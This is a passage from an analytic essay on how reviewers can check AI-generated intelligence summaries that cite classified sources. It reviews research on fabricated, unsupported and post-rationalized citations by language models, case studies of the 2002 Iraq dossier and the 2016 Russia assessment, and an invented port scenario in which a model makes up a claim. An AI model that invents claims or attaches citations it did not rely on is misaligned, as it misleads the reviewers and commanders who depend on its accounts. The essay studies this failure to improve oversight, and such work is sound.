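A joint committee of the FBI and the Justice Department relied on these reports when deciding whether to keep using an informant. One member said that the reports' limited scope left the committee in a "terrible decision-making position". The members were, in effect, reviewers who could not see the source. The FBI replied that length of service was a poor indicator of risk. Whether or not that is true, a model's track record would be no better than the work of the people who compile it.

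An informant's claim and a model's summary also differ in whether anyone can check them. Often nobody on the case officer's side can check what an informant heard on the quay, but the report that a model summarized is in an archive, and a dozen people may be allowed to read it. A reviewer who accepts the tests above as the best available may stop asking for a check that one of those people could do in five minutes. The analogy fits better when a foreign service has withheld the transcript or someone has destroyed the tape.

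An agency can write 300 invented reports, put a known caveat in each, have the AI tool summarize them, and count how many caveats the summaries omit. A handler could not do this with an informant. Nobody needs access to classified sources to run the test, and the agency can repeat it the day a supplier changes the model. The invented reports may be tidier than real ones, so auditors would still have to check claims drawn from real compartments.

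## What a citation proves to a reader who cannot open it

The four views differ on whether a citation can stand in for its source. On the strict view it can't, because a report number only identifies a document the reviewer isn't allowed to read. People who favor signatures or checking software accept a citation once a person or program with access has checked it against the report. A reviewer who judges claims using outside evidence needs the citation least, since he is testing whether the launchers arrived, regardless of what the report contains.

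Readers may take a citation to prove that the source exists, that it supports the sentence, or that the summary left out nothing important. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, similarly distinguishes a source's existence, its support for the specific claim, and its adequacy for the reader's purpose. For an intelligence reviewer, the source descriptor partly addresses adequacy, and omission is the greater worry. The reviewer can check fairly well whether the source exists, only partly whether it supports the sentence, and hardly at all whether the summary left out something important.

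### Existence

Where ICD 501 lets a reviewer search the catalogue, they can check that the cited report number exists and that its date and title match the endnote. A title on an unrelated subject, such as grain prices, can also show that the number belongs to the wrong report.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined about 23,000 links that ten commercial models and agents cited in answers to 100 research questions. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. By that test, each system invented between 3.0 and 13.3 percent of its links. The rate was 10.7 percent for the two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, and 4.8 percent for the eight models with ordinary web search. One agent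 produced most of the pair's links and had a much higher rate than the other, so the gap may be weak evidence about agents in general.

A page missing from the archive may still have existed, just as a document missing from a reviewer's catalogue may exist, so some of the "invented" links were probably real. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, at first overstated the number of invented citations more than tenfold because it counted temporary lookup failures as missing records. After the correction, only about 35 of 4,863 citations, or 0.7 percent, pointed to nothing. A reviewer whose catalogue search comes back empty should check that the search worked before suspecting the model.

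Two of the three models behind those citations almost never invented an identifier. The third invented about 15 percent of its identifiers, mostly clinical trial registration numbers that it produced from memory. This suggests that models invent identifiers mainly when they cite something they have not just retrieved.

Invented citations are also the easiest failure to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool to use while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a preliminary run, a smaller model used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. A classified system doesn't have to rely on the model to drop bad citations, because ordinary software can reject any report number that the search did not return.

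### Support

A real source may still not support the sentence that cites it. Jeong had an AI model read the title and abstract of each real paper that the agents had cited and judge whether it supported the claim. The model found no support for 15.9 percent of 4,649 citations. A second model, from a different developer, found none for 10.6 percent. In one case an agent stated that a vaccine was about 91 percent effective, which was roughly right, and named the correct trial, but the identifier it gave was for an eye study that never mentioned vaccines.

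By the first judge's count, about 740 real citations failed to support their claims, and 35 citations were invented. Checking only whether each cited source exists would therefore have caught fewer than one in twenty of the bad citations. If errors were independent and occurred at these rates, an eight-claim summary would have a 59 to 75 percent chance of containing at least one real citation that didn't support its claim.

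These rates depend on who does the judging. People without medical expertise who checked a small sample flagged fewer citations than the models did, and their agreement with the models was weak to moderate. In the paper's main table, the first judge found only partial support for 46.7 percent of citations, though the text at one point gives 28.1 percent. The size of this group matters because a sentence that drops "a colleague told him" from a report about launchers could well count as partly supported.

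A source's title helps the reviewer catch a bad citation only when the source is on the wrong subject. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at PricewaterhouseCoopers measured how much a title check would miss. They had 14 models answer research questions, drawn from a set of 130, by writing reports that cited web pages. Software tested each link, and an AI judge then scored whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim's facts. The table gives results for five of the models.

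| Model | Link works | Source is on topic | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reviewer with a title and a catalogue search can check roughly what the first two columns measure, but needs the text to check the third. For GPT-5.4, nearly half of the claims cited a page that was on the right subject but did not support them. A reviewer who saw only that a claim about a port cited a report on that port would have found nothing wrong.

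The third column probably understates support. The judge marked uncertain claims as failed, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, whether or not the model had meant it to cover them all. The team calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions. Support was still the weakest score for every model, including the three open-source ones. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that SourceCheckup, an earlier test of medical answers, had already found that valid links did not guarantee full support, even when the model had retrieved documents.

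### What a quotation adds

An agency can sometimes release one sentence from a report that it can't release in full. Suppose the endnote quotes "eight missile launchers are expected on Tuesday night". The reviewer can then compare the summary with the quotation and catch a wrong number, a wrong day, or "arrived" where the report had "expected".

A reader who cannot open the source can't tell what came before a quotation. If a summary quotes "eight missile launchers arrived on Tuesday night", the full sentence may begin "A colleague told him that", and the quotation would be word for word accurate but omit that the claim is secondhand. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in two open-source research systems, AI-Q and MS-Agent. An AI judge decided whether the full document supported each verbatim extract as it read on its own. It did not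 in 3.8 percent of AI-Q's 189 extracts and 6.4 percent of MS-Agent's 110. People agreed with the judge's exact label on 76 percent of 50 sentences, but those sentences were written by a system rather than quoted, so nobody has confirmed the rates for quotations.

The loss may be greater for classified reports, because the officer who releases an extract also removes material to protect secrets, as the writer of a tearline does.

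The quotation also has to be real. Rao and colleagues list fabricated quotations, whose text does not appear on the cited page, as a separate failure and did not count them. Ordinary software should therefore copy the passage from the report so that the model cannot reword it.

Quotations may help the model as well as the reviewer. In AI-Q, a chief agent writes the final report, mostly from other agents' notes, and Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7 percent of the report's errors to that agent. When they replaced the notes with raw extracts and told the chief agent to avoid uncited information, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5 percentage points. Systems also made far fewer errors when they summarized one document at a time, with error rates of 0.9 percent in MS-Agent and 14.9 percent in TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's search step, which summarizes all the results of a search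 together, had an error rate of 62 percent, counting missing or incomplete citations as well as unsupported statements. The three systems use different models, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Still, an office that wants reliable citations has some reason to have its tool summarize the port reports separately before combining them.

### Citations the model did not rely on

A source can support a sentence without being where the sentence came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a paper on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document influenced it. A model may instead answer from its training data and then attach a passage with similar words, which they call post-rationalization.

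To test for this, they had Command R+, a model built to give cited answers, answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They then copied a few words from a cited statement into another passage and asked the question again. When the words went into a relevant passage that the model had not cited the first time, 57 percent of the answers that repeated the statement cited the altered passage. For a random passage, the rate was 12 percent. The 57 percent comes from one test of one 2024 model and doesn't mean that the model attached 57 percent of all its citations this way.

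Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured how often it cited each passage without the added words. They also counted every claim, including those whose wording did not reappear. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available. When they added the words to relevant passages the model had not cited, its citations moved in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9 percent on a set of web texts.

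Their comparison also exposed a flaw in one way of running the test. When they added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90 percent of the time. But it cited the passage every time without the added words, so the high rate doesn't show that the words caused the citation. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search and to reach correct answers. None cited measurably more faithfully, and one did slightly worse.

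The interpretation is open to dispute, because once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it is arguably following its instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and have not checked by hand how often that reading fits.

A cited report can support a sentence even if the model didn't rely on it, but the endnote may then mislead the reviewer about where the claim came from. Suppose the model takes the number of launchers from the port official's report but cites a foreign service's report that gives the same number. The endnote will describe the foreign service's source, so the reviewer won't learn that the sentence came from hearsay. If the CIA later withdraws the official's report, a search for sentences that cite it will miss this one.

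Neither an attestation nor a verdict-only check can detect this. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that methods which compare the finished text with its source have no access to how the model produced it. The summary's author can run a cruder test by changing "eight" to "twelve" in a copy of the cited report and running the tool on the copy. If the new draft still gives eight launchers and cites the same report, the number came from somewhere else. She should do this several times, because a model can give different answers to identical inputs.

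### Omissions

A reviewer cannot tell from a list of citations whether the list is complete. If the tool ignored Wednesday's image of the empty quay, the endnotes would look the same as if no satellite had passed over the port that day.

Few studies measure omission, partly because a grader has to know everything the summary should have mentioned. The nearest evidence here is a single case, in which experts reviewed an AI-written survey of research on cross-education, where training one limb also strengthens the other. *Peer-reviewed by human experts* reports wrong citations, too few citations, and sentences with none. Of the survey's 62 citations, 52 led to free copies. The reviewers did not report what share of the relevant literature was free, so this figure doesn't measure omission, but it is what one would expect if the tool cited whatever it could reach. Similarly, a tool on JWICS can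 reach only what its user is allowed to open.

The same survey listed some works more than once, with the journal's copy and a public archive's copy as separate references. A reader who counted references would have overestimated the evidence. An intelligence reviewer faces the same risk when one informant's story appears under two report numbers.

Letting the tool search more to reduce omissions may make its citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of searches and other tool calls that two models could make, from 2 to 150. The share of claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet at least 92 percent of links still worked and led to pages on the right topic, so a reviewer who could see only report numbers and titles would not have noticed the decline. The experiment didn't measure whether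 longer searches found more of the important evidence, so we can't tell from it whether they are worth the weaker citations.

### From open documents to classified ones

All these tests used open documents. In the tests of whether a source supported the claim citing it, the grader, usually another model, could read at least part of the source. The results therefore show how often citations mislead someone who reads only the reference, but the rates could be higher or lower in classified systems.

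A tool on a classified network can be restricted to a fixed collection, which should make invented sources rarer than on the open web. It may be harder to ensure that the cited sources support the claims, because intelligence reports contain more hearsay and caveats than most web pages. Onweller and colleagues excluded systems that cite an organization's internal documents. Khan and Bhuyan found that rates varied as much as fivefold between collections with the same model and prompt, and they warn against treating one collection's rate as a property of the model.

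Air University has published a question from the 55th Wing that singles out objectivity, independence of political considerations and traceability to sources, but the Air Force's listing shows no answer. The wing's staff note that a model may invent its sources entirely and that a human analyst who did so would not be trusted. A broader version, Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, adds questions about how to feed Air Force data to the models and lists two student papers from 2025. In one, ChatGPT matched a human team's classification of the political aims in past wars in 60 percent of cases, and DeepSeek did so in 53 percent. The other recommends retrieval as a remedy for invented answers and outdated knowledge, but advises against wide deployment until research has dealt with cost, data and security problems. As Air University summarizes them, neither paper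 tests whether a cited source supports a claim.

An audit of a sample of citations to classified sources would show how far readers can trust them, provided that the graders came from outside the office that wrote the summaries, could open every source and also looked for omissions. If 30 of 300 citations did not support their claims, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 14 percent. That is precise enough to tell whether the tool is closer to the 11 to 16 percent in Jeong's biomedical test or to the 1 percent that MS-Agent achieved on single documents. The graders should know the subject, since Jeong's results changed with the judge, and two of them should grade some of the same citations to measure how often they agree.

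The agency could then publish the error rates without releasing any of the reporting. The Justice Department's inspector general has similarly published error counts for FBI surveillance applications whose contents remain largely secret.

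## Two cases where few reviewers saw the decisive report

The second point of dispute is whether a small group with access can check a claim on everyone else's behalf. The audits of the FBI's Woods procedures show how many errors can remain after someone signs off on a document, but not what happens when the group leaves out the people who know the subject best or admits them a few hours before the deadline. Two disputes over human-written documents show this, one about a British dossier on Iraq in 2002 and the other about an American assessment of Russian election interference in 2016.

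Neither case can show how often a model misreads a report, or whether a signer trusts a machine's draft more than a colleague's. The human writers had read the reports they relied on, but when a model writes the draft, it may be that nobody has. The cases also aren't typical, because officials investigated them over political fights, and compartments that work don't get inquiries. But in both cases, agencies chose who could see the decisive report, and those people told outsiders something about it. Both steps would be the same if software had written the first draft.

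### Britain, 2002: a report for twelve readers

In September 2002 the British government was preparing a public dossier on Iraq's weapons. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials, was responsible for its contents. The Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS), the analytic arm of the Ministry of Defence, sent comments on the drafts. Brian Jones ran the DIS branch of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons specialists.

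The Iraq Inquiry (2016), an official investigation of Britain's part in the war, describes a report that the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) issued on September 11, 2002. In it, an Iraqi official with a background in the chemical weapons program claimed that the regime had sped up production of chemical and biological agents, that senior workers were working seven days a week, and that there were more facilities than trusted staff to run them. He added that an order had come about two weeks earlier to stop production and decontaminate the machinery. The account reached SIS through an intermediary, who explained the order as preparation for the return of UN inspectors. SIS labeled the report "high impact" and described the intermediary, not the official, as "a new source on trial with direct access".

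The report went to twelve named officials, and Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of SIS, approved the list himself. The list included John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, and Julian Miller, who chaired a key drafting meeting, but not the heads of two other intelligence agencies or anyone in Jones's branch.

According to the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), by a committee under Lord Butler, SIS hoped that the source would become a major asset. He had indicated that he could soon provide critical further intelligence, and SIS wanted as few people as possible to know he existed during that early period. SIS's technical experts had taken a provisional view that the service should issue the report. Dearlove later told the Iraq Inquiry that SIS could not hold back something potentially so important.

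Scarlett circulated a new draft of the dossier on September 16 and wanted final comments by 1 p.m. the next day. The draft now included a JIC judgment that Iraq had "continued to produce chemical and biological agents". Early on September 17, a DIS official objected that the evidence on chemical agents supported only "has probably", and called the word "confirms" in another passage "totally inappropriate". At Miller's meeting that day, the SIS representative told the DIS staff that very sensitive new intelligence, which nobody showed them, supported the wording, and Miller agreed.

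Jones came back from leave on September 18 and put his objections in writing the next day. His staff had seen no intelligence that "shows" Iraq was still making chemical agents, though they judged that it probably was. On September 20 his chemical warfare expert objected to the draft foreword, in which the prime minister, Tony Blair, said he believed the intelligence had established continued production "beyond doubt". Jones later explained that his staff had no evidence of weapons being made, or of recent tests or field trials. His staff were using one of the outside checks described earlier, asking what else should be true if the claim held. The dossier came out on September 24 with the stronger wording.

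### Assurances in place of the report

The specialists who were overruled had not read the report, and the Iraq Inquiry found that some of their managers had not read it either. Air Marshal Joe French, who headed Defence Intelligence, said he had seen the report, although he was not on the distribution list. He had received no further briefing on it. His deputy, Tony Cragg, had not seen it and did not know what it contained. Jones's director, Dr Roper, had not seen it either. An SIS officer had told him about it in a short telephone call, and someone had assured him that French and Cragg had both read it.

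Roper thought his superiors had checked the report. French wrote that he would have expected the specialists below him who were working on the dossier to know the background to the report, if not the report itself. None of the people responsible for judging chemical weapons reporting had read it. According to the Butler Review, the JIC had no reason to know this.

The most important caveat also got lost in these conversations. SIS had written that the source was "on trial", but Cragg later said he had understood the intelligence to be "seen as reliable". Dearlove told the Butler Review that he had warned Blair on September 12 that the source was unproven. But the diary of Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications chief, records SIS as confident that "this stuff was real". The meeting covered several sources, so the remark may not have been about this one alone. A written attestation with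 an entry for caveats would have shown Cragg and Roper the words "on trial" without identifying the source.

The managers had reasons for their decision. Cragg thought that the wording fitted years of other intelligence and that Jones's memo confirmed the judgment was probably right. French saw differences over emphasis as a normal part of reaching agreement. Lord Hutton, a judge who investigated the death of the weapons expert David Kelly, found that senior officials had considered Jones's concerns before the JIC approved the text.

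Dearlove and Scarlett disagree about how the report affected the dossier. Dearlove told the Iraq Inquiry that he had forbidden any use of the report's material because he wanted to keep the source for the coming inspections. Scarlett said in evidence that the report "did famously influence" the text. Both accounts could be accurate, since drafters can keep a report's details out of a document and still delete "probably" because of it. The Butler committee found that the report had a major effect on how certain the dossier sounded. An endnote check would have missed this influence because the drafters didn't need to cite the report for any sentence.

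### The withdrawal, and who heard about it

On September 23 SIS issued a second report from the same chain of sources. It described nerve agents in various containers, including "linked hollow glass spheres", the kind of technical detail that Jones's staff were there to judge. The report came too late to affect the dossier. SIS reissued the reporting in April 2003 but did not tell Scarlett that it had doubts about the chain.

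In July 2003 SIS withdrew both reports. After the invasion its officers had interviewed the supposed source, who denied providing the information. SIS later also withdrew the separate report behind the dossier's best-known claim, that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The Butler committee provisionally concluded that Iraq had possessed few if any chemical or biological weapons fit for use. Even Jones's "probably" may therefore have been too strong, so better access for his staff might have made the dossier more cautious but still wrong.

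News of the withdrawal spread slowly. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, learned of it in September 2003, when SIS asked him to let a parliamentary committee see the reports. Blair and his defense secretary, Geoff Hoon, found out only through the Butler Review the following year, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*. Hutton, who took evidence about the dossier in August and September 2003, was not told. Blair's spokesman explained that SIS was still validating the intelligence and that Hutton had been investigating the 45-minute claim, not the wider picture. An agency with a record of the documents each report had influenced could at least have notified their authors, as with the withdrawn port report.

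The parliamentary committee is the most instructive part of the case for anyone who relies on a cleared group. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies for Parliament, looked into the DIS complaints. In September 2003 it reported that it had seen the restricted intelligence and understood "the basis on which" the JIC and the head of Defence Intelligence had taken their view. In its reply, the UK government stressed how much classified material the committee had seen.

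By then SIS had withdrawn the reports. A letter from Dearlove's office, which the Iraq Inquiry quotes, recorded that he had told the committee so at a hearing on July 17. The committee's published report did not mention the withdrawal. Its statement can be defended as literally true, because it explained why officials believed something in September 2002 and did not claim that the source had been truthful. But a reader without access would have taken it as assurance that the sensitive intelligence was sound. Straw had approved the disclosure of the two reports only two days before the committee's findings went to Parliament, which may have left little time to reconsider the wording.

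### The Butler Review's verdict

The Butler Review accepted that SIS had good reason to give a new source unusual protection. It still judged that SIS and senior DIS managers should have arranged for the experts to see the report, and it found no insurmountable obstacle. The committee recognized that senior officials may sometimes overrule specialists on points of detail, but it did not think this was such a case, because the judgment depended on technical analysis that only a few people could do. Excluding the experts had also deprived SIS of help in testing its source.

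SIS's internal checks were weaker than they looked. Until the mid-1990s, the officers who ran informants were separate from those who checked the resulting reports. SIS then merged the two functions into teams under one leader, who was responsible for output. Two witnesses told the committee that this had weakened the checking, and one added that the checkers were increasingly junior. Dearlove replied that SIS had introduced a tough new evaluation process between 1999 and 2001, but he conceded that it lacked the staff to apply the process to every case. The committee also found that intelligence on four other subjects, including Libya and the nuclear smuggler A.Q. Khan, had largely proved right, and it credited teams whose members could see the available reporting.

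The Butler Review recommended that agencies should always look for a way to show technical reports to "the most expert available analysis" without endangering sources. The UK government's formal response, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction: Implementation of Its Conclusions* (2005), accepted this. SIS and the DIS agreed on a procedure for distributing sensitive reports more widely "when necessary", and the other agencies joined it. The published description does not include who decides when it is necessary. Jones learned of the hidden report because officials had to explain why they were ignoring his staff. A specialist who is not in such a dispute may never learn that there is a report to ask for.

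### United States, 2016: the whole circle, at the last minute

On December 6, 2016, President Obama asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, for a full review of Russian activity around that year's election. The result, dated December 30, was an Intelligence Community Assessment, a formal judgment on behalf of several agencies. It concluded that Vladimir Putin wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton, and that he "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The last conclusion has been disputed ever since.

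Most of the public detail about how officials checked it comes from the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025). John Ratcliffe, Trump's appointee as CIA director, ordered the review in May 2025 and declassified it on July 2. In a CIA (2025) press release, he accused the agency heads of 2016 of creating "a politically charged environment". The reviewers came from the CIA's own analytic directorate, which had supplied the assessment's main authors, and no other agency coordinated on their findings. The reviewers may have had reasons to be harsh on the former leadership and gentle on the analysts.

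The "aspired" judgment depended mainly on one CIA report. The agency collected the information in July, but its director, John Brennan, tightly restricted access to it, and the CIA issued no serialized report until the week of December 19. The CIA's drafters already knew the information through a special compartmented team that Brennan had set up. Most of the other contributors, coordinators and reviewers did not get access to the compartment until the meeting on December 19, the only time the agencies went through the draft together line by line.

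The drafters had less than a week to write and less than two days to coordinate with colleagues elsewhere before formal review began at the CIA on December 20. Because of the compartments, reviewers worked from paper copies that staff carried by hand between buildings, during a holiday week. Admiral Mike Rogers, who ran the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote to Brennan that his analysts were less than "fully comfortable" because they had so little time to study the reporting. One CIA manager recalled that some important analysts lacked clearance for the most controversial parts and saw pieces of the draft out of context.

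The CIA team judged that haste and the use of paper copies had probably led reviewers to focus on precise wording and sourcing rather than on questions about the argument, which take longer to consider. One of the lead authors was surprised by how few changes reviewers suggested to such a long and sensitive paper. Reviewers of AI drafts could easily focus on sourcing in the same way, and concentrate on checking links when given a list of thirty. The 2016 assessment cited 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources. The CIA team considered its sourcing better than that of most such papers and found faults elsewhere.

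The process also left out two bodies with relevant expertise, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. The National Intelligence Council, which normally runs such assessments, received the final draft only hours before publication. Yet the most highly classified version later went to more than 200 US officials, which the CIA team took as a reason to doubt that the earlier restrictions had been justified. The assessment could reasonably have had more readers than the report, since a policymaker who reads a conclusion learns less about a source than an analyst who reads the report. But this does not explain why analysts who had to approve the conclusion saw the report so late.

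### One clause, five readings

The CIA report on Putin's intentions included a clause whose position in the sentence made its meaning unclear. A senior CIA operations officer said that "five people read it five ways". All five presumably had permission to read the report, so giving more people access would not have settled what the clause meant.

In 2025 the CIA reviewers went back to the raw reporting and found that the serialized report had reproduced the clause accurately and that the 2016 authors' interpretation fitted the raw material best. Most readers of serialized reports never have the access needed to make this check. The finding supports the authors on the most disputed point but doesn't establish what Putin wanted. The reviewers accepted the report as credible, though they thought the authors should have been clearer about the uncertainty over how the source had acquired the information.

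The reviewers were more critical of what the assessment left out. It cited part of one credible report to support the first two goals, undermining American democracy and damaging Clinton, but omitted information in the same report that conflicted with the third. A few other credible reports, which the assessment did not cite, also suggested that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. The CIA team thought that including them would have strengthened the paper, even if its conclusion had stayed the same, by showing readers that the authors had weighed the contrary evidence.

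The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in the "aspired" judgment. The NSA had only moderate confidence because the sources were few and uncorroborated and another explanation was possible. The 2025 reviewers sided with the NSA. They also criticized the agency heads for adding, at the FBI's insistence, a two-page annex on the Steele dossier, a set of unverified claims about Trump and Russia compiled by a former British intelligence officer. According to an accompanying note, the material had played no part in the conclusions, but the main text listed the annex as a fourth supporting point for "aspired". Brennan had argued in writing that the information should be included.

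Others who examined the assessment reached different verdicts. The Senate Intelligence Committee, then chaired by a Republican, published a bipartisan review in April 2020. It found that the assessment was coherent and well supported, that the NSA's disagreement was reasonable and openly handled, that analysts had felt no political pressure, and that the Steele material had not supported any of the judgments. Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee, who began their investigation while their party held the majority, concluded the opposite about Putin's preference. Their report, released by Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard in July 2025, argued that the "aspired" judgment relied on an unclear sentence fragment and that its authors had ignored or selectively quoted contrary intelligence.

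Brennan and Clapper replied in the New York Times later that month that the Steele material had not been a source for the analysis and that the Senate committee had confirmed the main findings. Investigators on both sides had far more access than the public and still disagreed about how much to rely on one report. Outside readers can't settle that disagreement by counting how many cleared groups agree. They can see that the CIA review and the House staff both describe contrary reporting that was left out, although both accounts come from critics of the 2016 leadership and may have drawn on the same files.

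### Access, expertise and time

The two groups failed in different ways.

| | Britain, 2002 | United States, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the decisive report | Twelve named officials and a few others | CIA drafters early; most other contributors on December 19 |
| Who had expertise but no access | Jones's chemical and biological specialists | Two agencies and some key analysts and managers |
| Time to comment | Less than a day on the draft of September 16 | Less than two days of coordination, then review during a holiday week |
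| What went wrong | Certain wording, based partly on a report that SIS later withdrew | Contrary reporting left out and, on the CIA's later view, too much confidence |
| Check most likely to help | Specialists read the report, with its source descriptor | Someone outside the drafting team searches for contrary reporting |

In the British case, a specialist with access would have known at once that the certainty came from a source "on trial". It is less clear that a specialist would have recognised that the story was false, because the technical details might have seemed plausible and SIS could not question the supposed origin of the information until after the invasion. A specialist's access would most likely have led to the word "probably" being added to the claim. A person without access could have achieved nearly the same result by insisting that a claim should not be stated as fact when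 it was based on one new source whose reporting the experts had not read.

In the American case, checking each citation would not have helped much. The assessment quoted the report selectively, but the report did support the two goals for which it was cited. A verdict-only check on those sentences would correctly have returned "supported", and a signer who read only the relevant passage would have agreed. The report conflicted with a different sentence in the assessment. To find that conflict, somebody would have had to read the cited reports in full and compare them with every main judgment, and nobody had time for that in the third week of December.

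Software with access might do that part well. It could quickly search all 173 reports and list every passage that seems to conflict with each judgment. No one else would need to be read in if the tool ran inside the compartment and gave its list to the authors and their cleared reviewers. The list would still help only if someone acted on it, and the 2016 authors evidently had at least one of the conflicting passages.

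Software would be much less useful for the ambiguous clause. A checker that returned "supported" would have hidden the other four readings. Asking the same model five times would not replace asking five people, because the model may repeat one interpretation. An agency could instead have two members of the compartment separately write down what a passage means before either sees the draft. If their answers differ, the reviewer can learn that cleared readers disagree about the source without learning what it contains.

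In the British case, permission-filtered retrieval would have reproduced the original problem. A tool running with Jones's permissions would have had no grounds for more than "probably". A tool running with Scarlett's permissions would have had the new report and might well have dropped the qualifier. Anyone comparing the two drafts would have been tempted to trust the one based on more intelligence, as the DIS managers did, but SIS later withdrew the new report.

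In both cases, showing the report to the missing experts seems to carry little added risk. By the earlier illustrative estimate, including three of Jones's specialists would have raised the yearly risk of exposure from 1.2 to 1.5 percent, and including ten more analysts in 2016 would have added less than one percentage point to the 18 percent for two hundred readers. SIS could fairly object that the risk is higher than that average in the first weeks with a new source, but that is a reason to wait before using the report to strengthen a public claim, and the dossier's drafters used it within a week.

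## One summary checked under three limits of access and time

The third dispute is whether reviewers are limited more by lack of permission or by lack of time. The answer affects whether agencies should spend more on widening access or on getting sources to reviewers faster.

### Published times and deadlines

Very little is public about how long it takes to check a classified source. An article in The Cipher Brief says that an analyst may receive machine-generated correlations in seconds but still wait "hours or days" for coordination between agencies, validation of sources or approval. It doesn't separate the three, so the wait could be mostly for permission or mostly for someone to have time to look. The article also describes a hypothetical commander who gets a validated assessment from an AI system in the 30 minutes before a meeting, but it doesn't explain how the validation could be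 done that quickly.

ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* sets deadlines for requests to share an agency's ORCON report further. The agency must review a request within three days, then give its decision or justify taking longer, generally no more than seven days. If the request concerns urgent action, such as a military operation or an arrest, the agency has at most 24 hours. When a threat to life or the homeland requires an answer in under eight hours, the requester treats the situation as an emergency under Executive Order 13526. The guidance sets no deadline for reading someone in to a compartment, and ODNI appears not to have published how often agencies meet the ORCON deadlines.

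There seems to be no public figure for how long it takes to fetch a cited report from another network. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, describes analysts who search each agency's collection by hand, often with a different tool for each. It calls moving files one at a time from the unclassified network "time-consuming" but gives no number. An older CIA article, *Failing to Keep Up*, describes moving between computer environments as "anything but a natural process".

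In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people took about two and a half minutes to check a claim using ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and about one minute using a model's explanation instead. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people did ten checking tasks on an AI summary of 60 open documents, in which software had already highlighted the relevant passages. With the documents in a plain list, participants took about 12 minutes and got 6.3 tasks right on average. When the software arranged the documents by their relation to the summary, they took about 8 minutes and got 8.6 right. Most of the improvement came from tasks such as identifying topics, and the layout made little difference to finding a claim that the sources contradicted or did not support.

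Software is much faster, though it also has to wait for documents. *RefVerifier* (2026) took a median of 634 seconds to check scientific manuscripts containing a median of about 60 claims, or roughly ten seconds per claim. Retrieving the cited papers took 35 to 91 percent of that time, mainly because of download limits. Retrieval may well take an even larger share on classified networks, where transfers need review.

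### Eight claims about a port

In this invented example, an AI tool has written a summary for a naval commander who must decide tonight whether to keep a ship out of missile range of the port. The summary is worded so that all the reviewers are allowed to read it. The times are also invented and include finding and reading the whole report.

| Claim | Where the source is | Time to open it | What is wrong with the claim |
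|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A cargo ship docked on Tuesday evening | Reviewer's own network | 5 minutes | Nothing |
| 2. The port closed to commercial traffic on Monday | Reviewer's own network | 5 minutes | Nothing |
| 3. The heavy crane returned to service last week | Reviewer's own network | 5 minutes | Nothing |
| 4. Eight long vehicles stood on the quay on Tuesday night | Another network | 40 minutes | Nothing |
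| 5. Eight launchers arrived on Tuesday night | Another network | 40 minutes | The source heard this from a colleague |
| 6. A missile battalion has moved to the port | Compartment | 40 minutes, with access | The intercept says only that the battalion should prepare to move |
| 7. Two missile officers visited the port on Sunday | Compartment | 40 minutes, with access | Nothing |
| 8. The launchers will be ready to fire by Saturday | No source cited | None | The model invented it |

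The last claim may be the most dangerous, because a commander who believes it could decide that sailing past on Thursday is safe.

### A duty officer with thirty minutes

The duty officer has every permission, including access to the compartment, but the commander wants the summary in half an hour. He opens the sources for claims 1 to 3 in 15 minutes and finds all three claims accurate. He can't open any of the remaining sources in the 15 minutes he has left.

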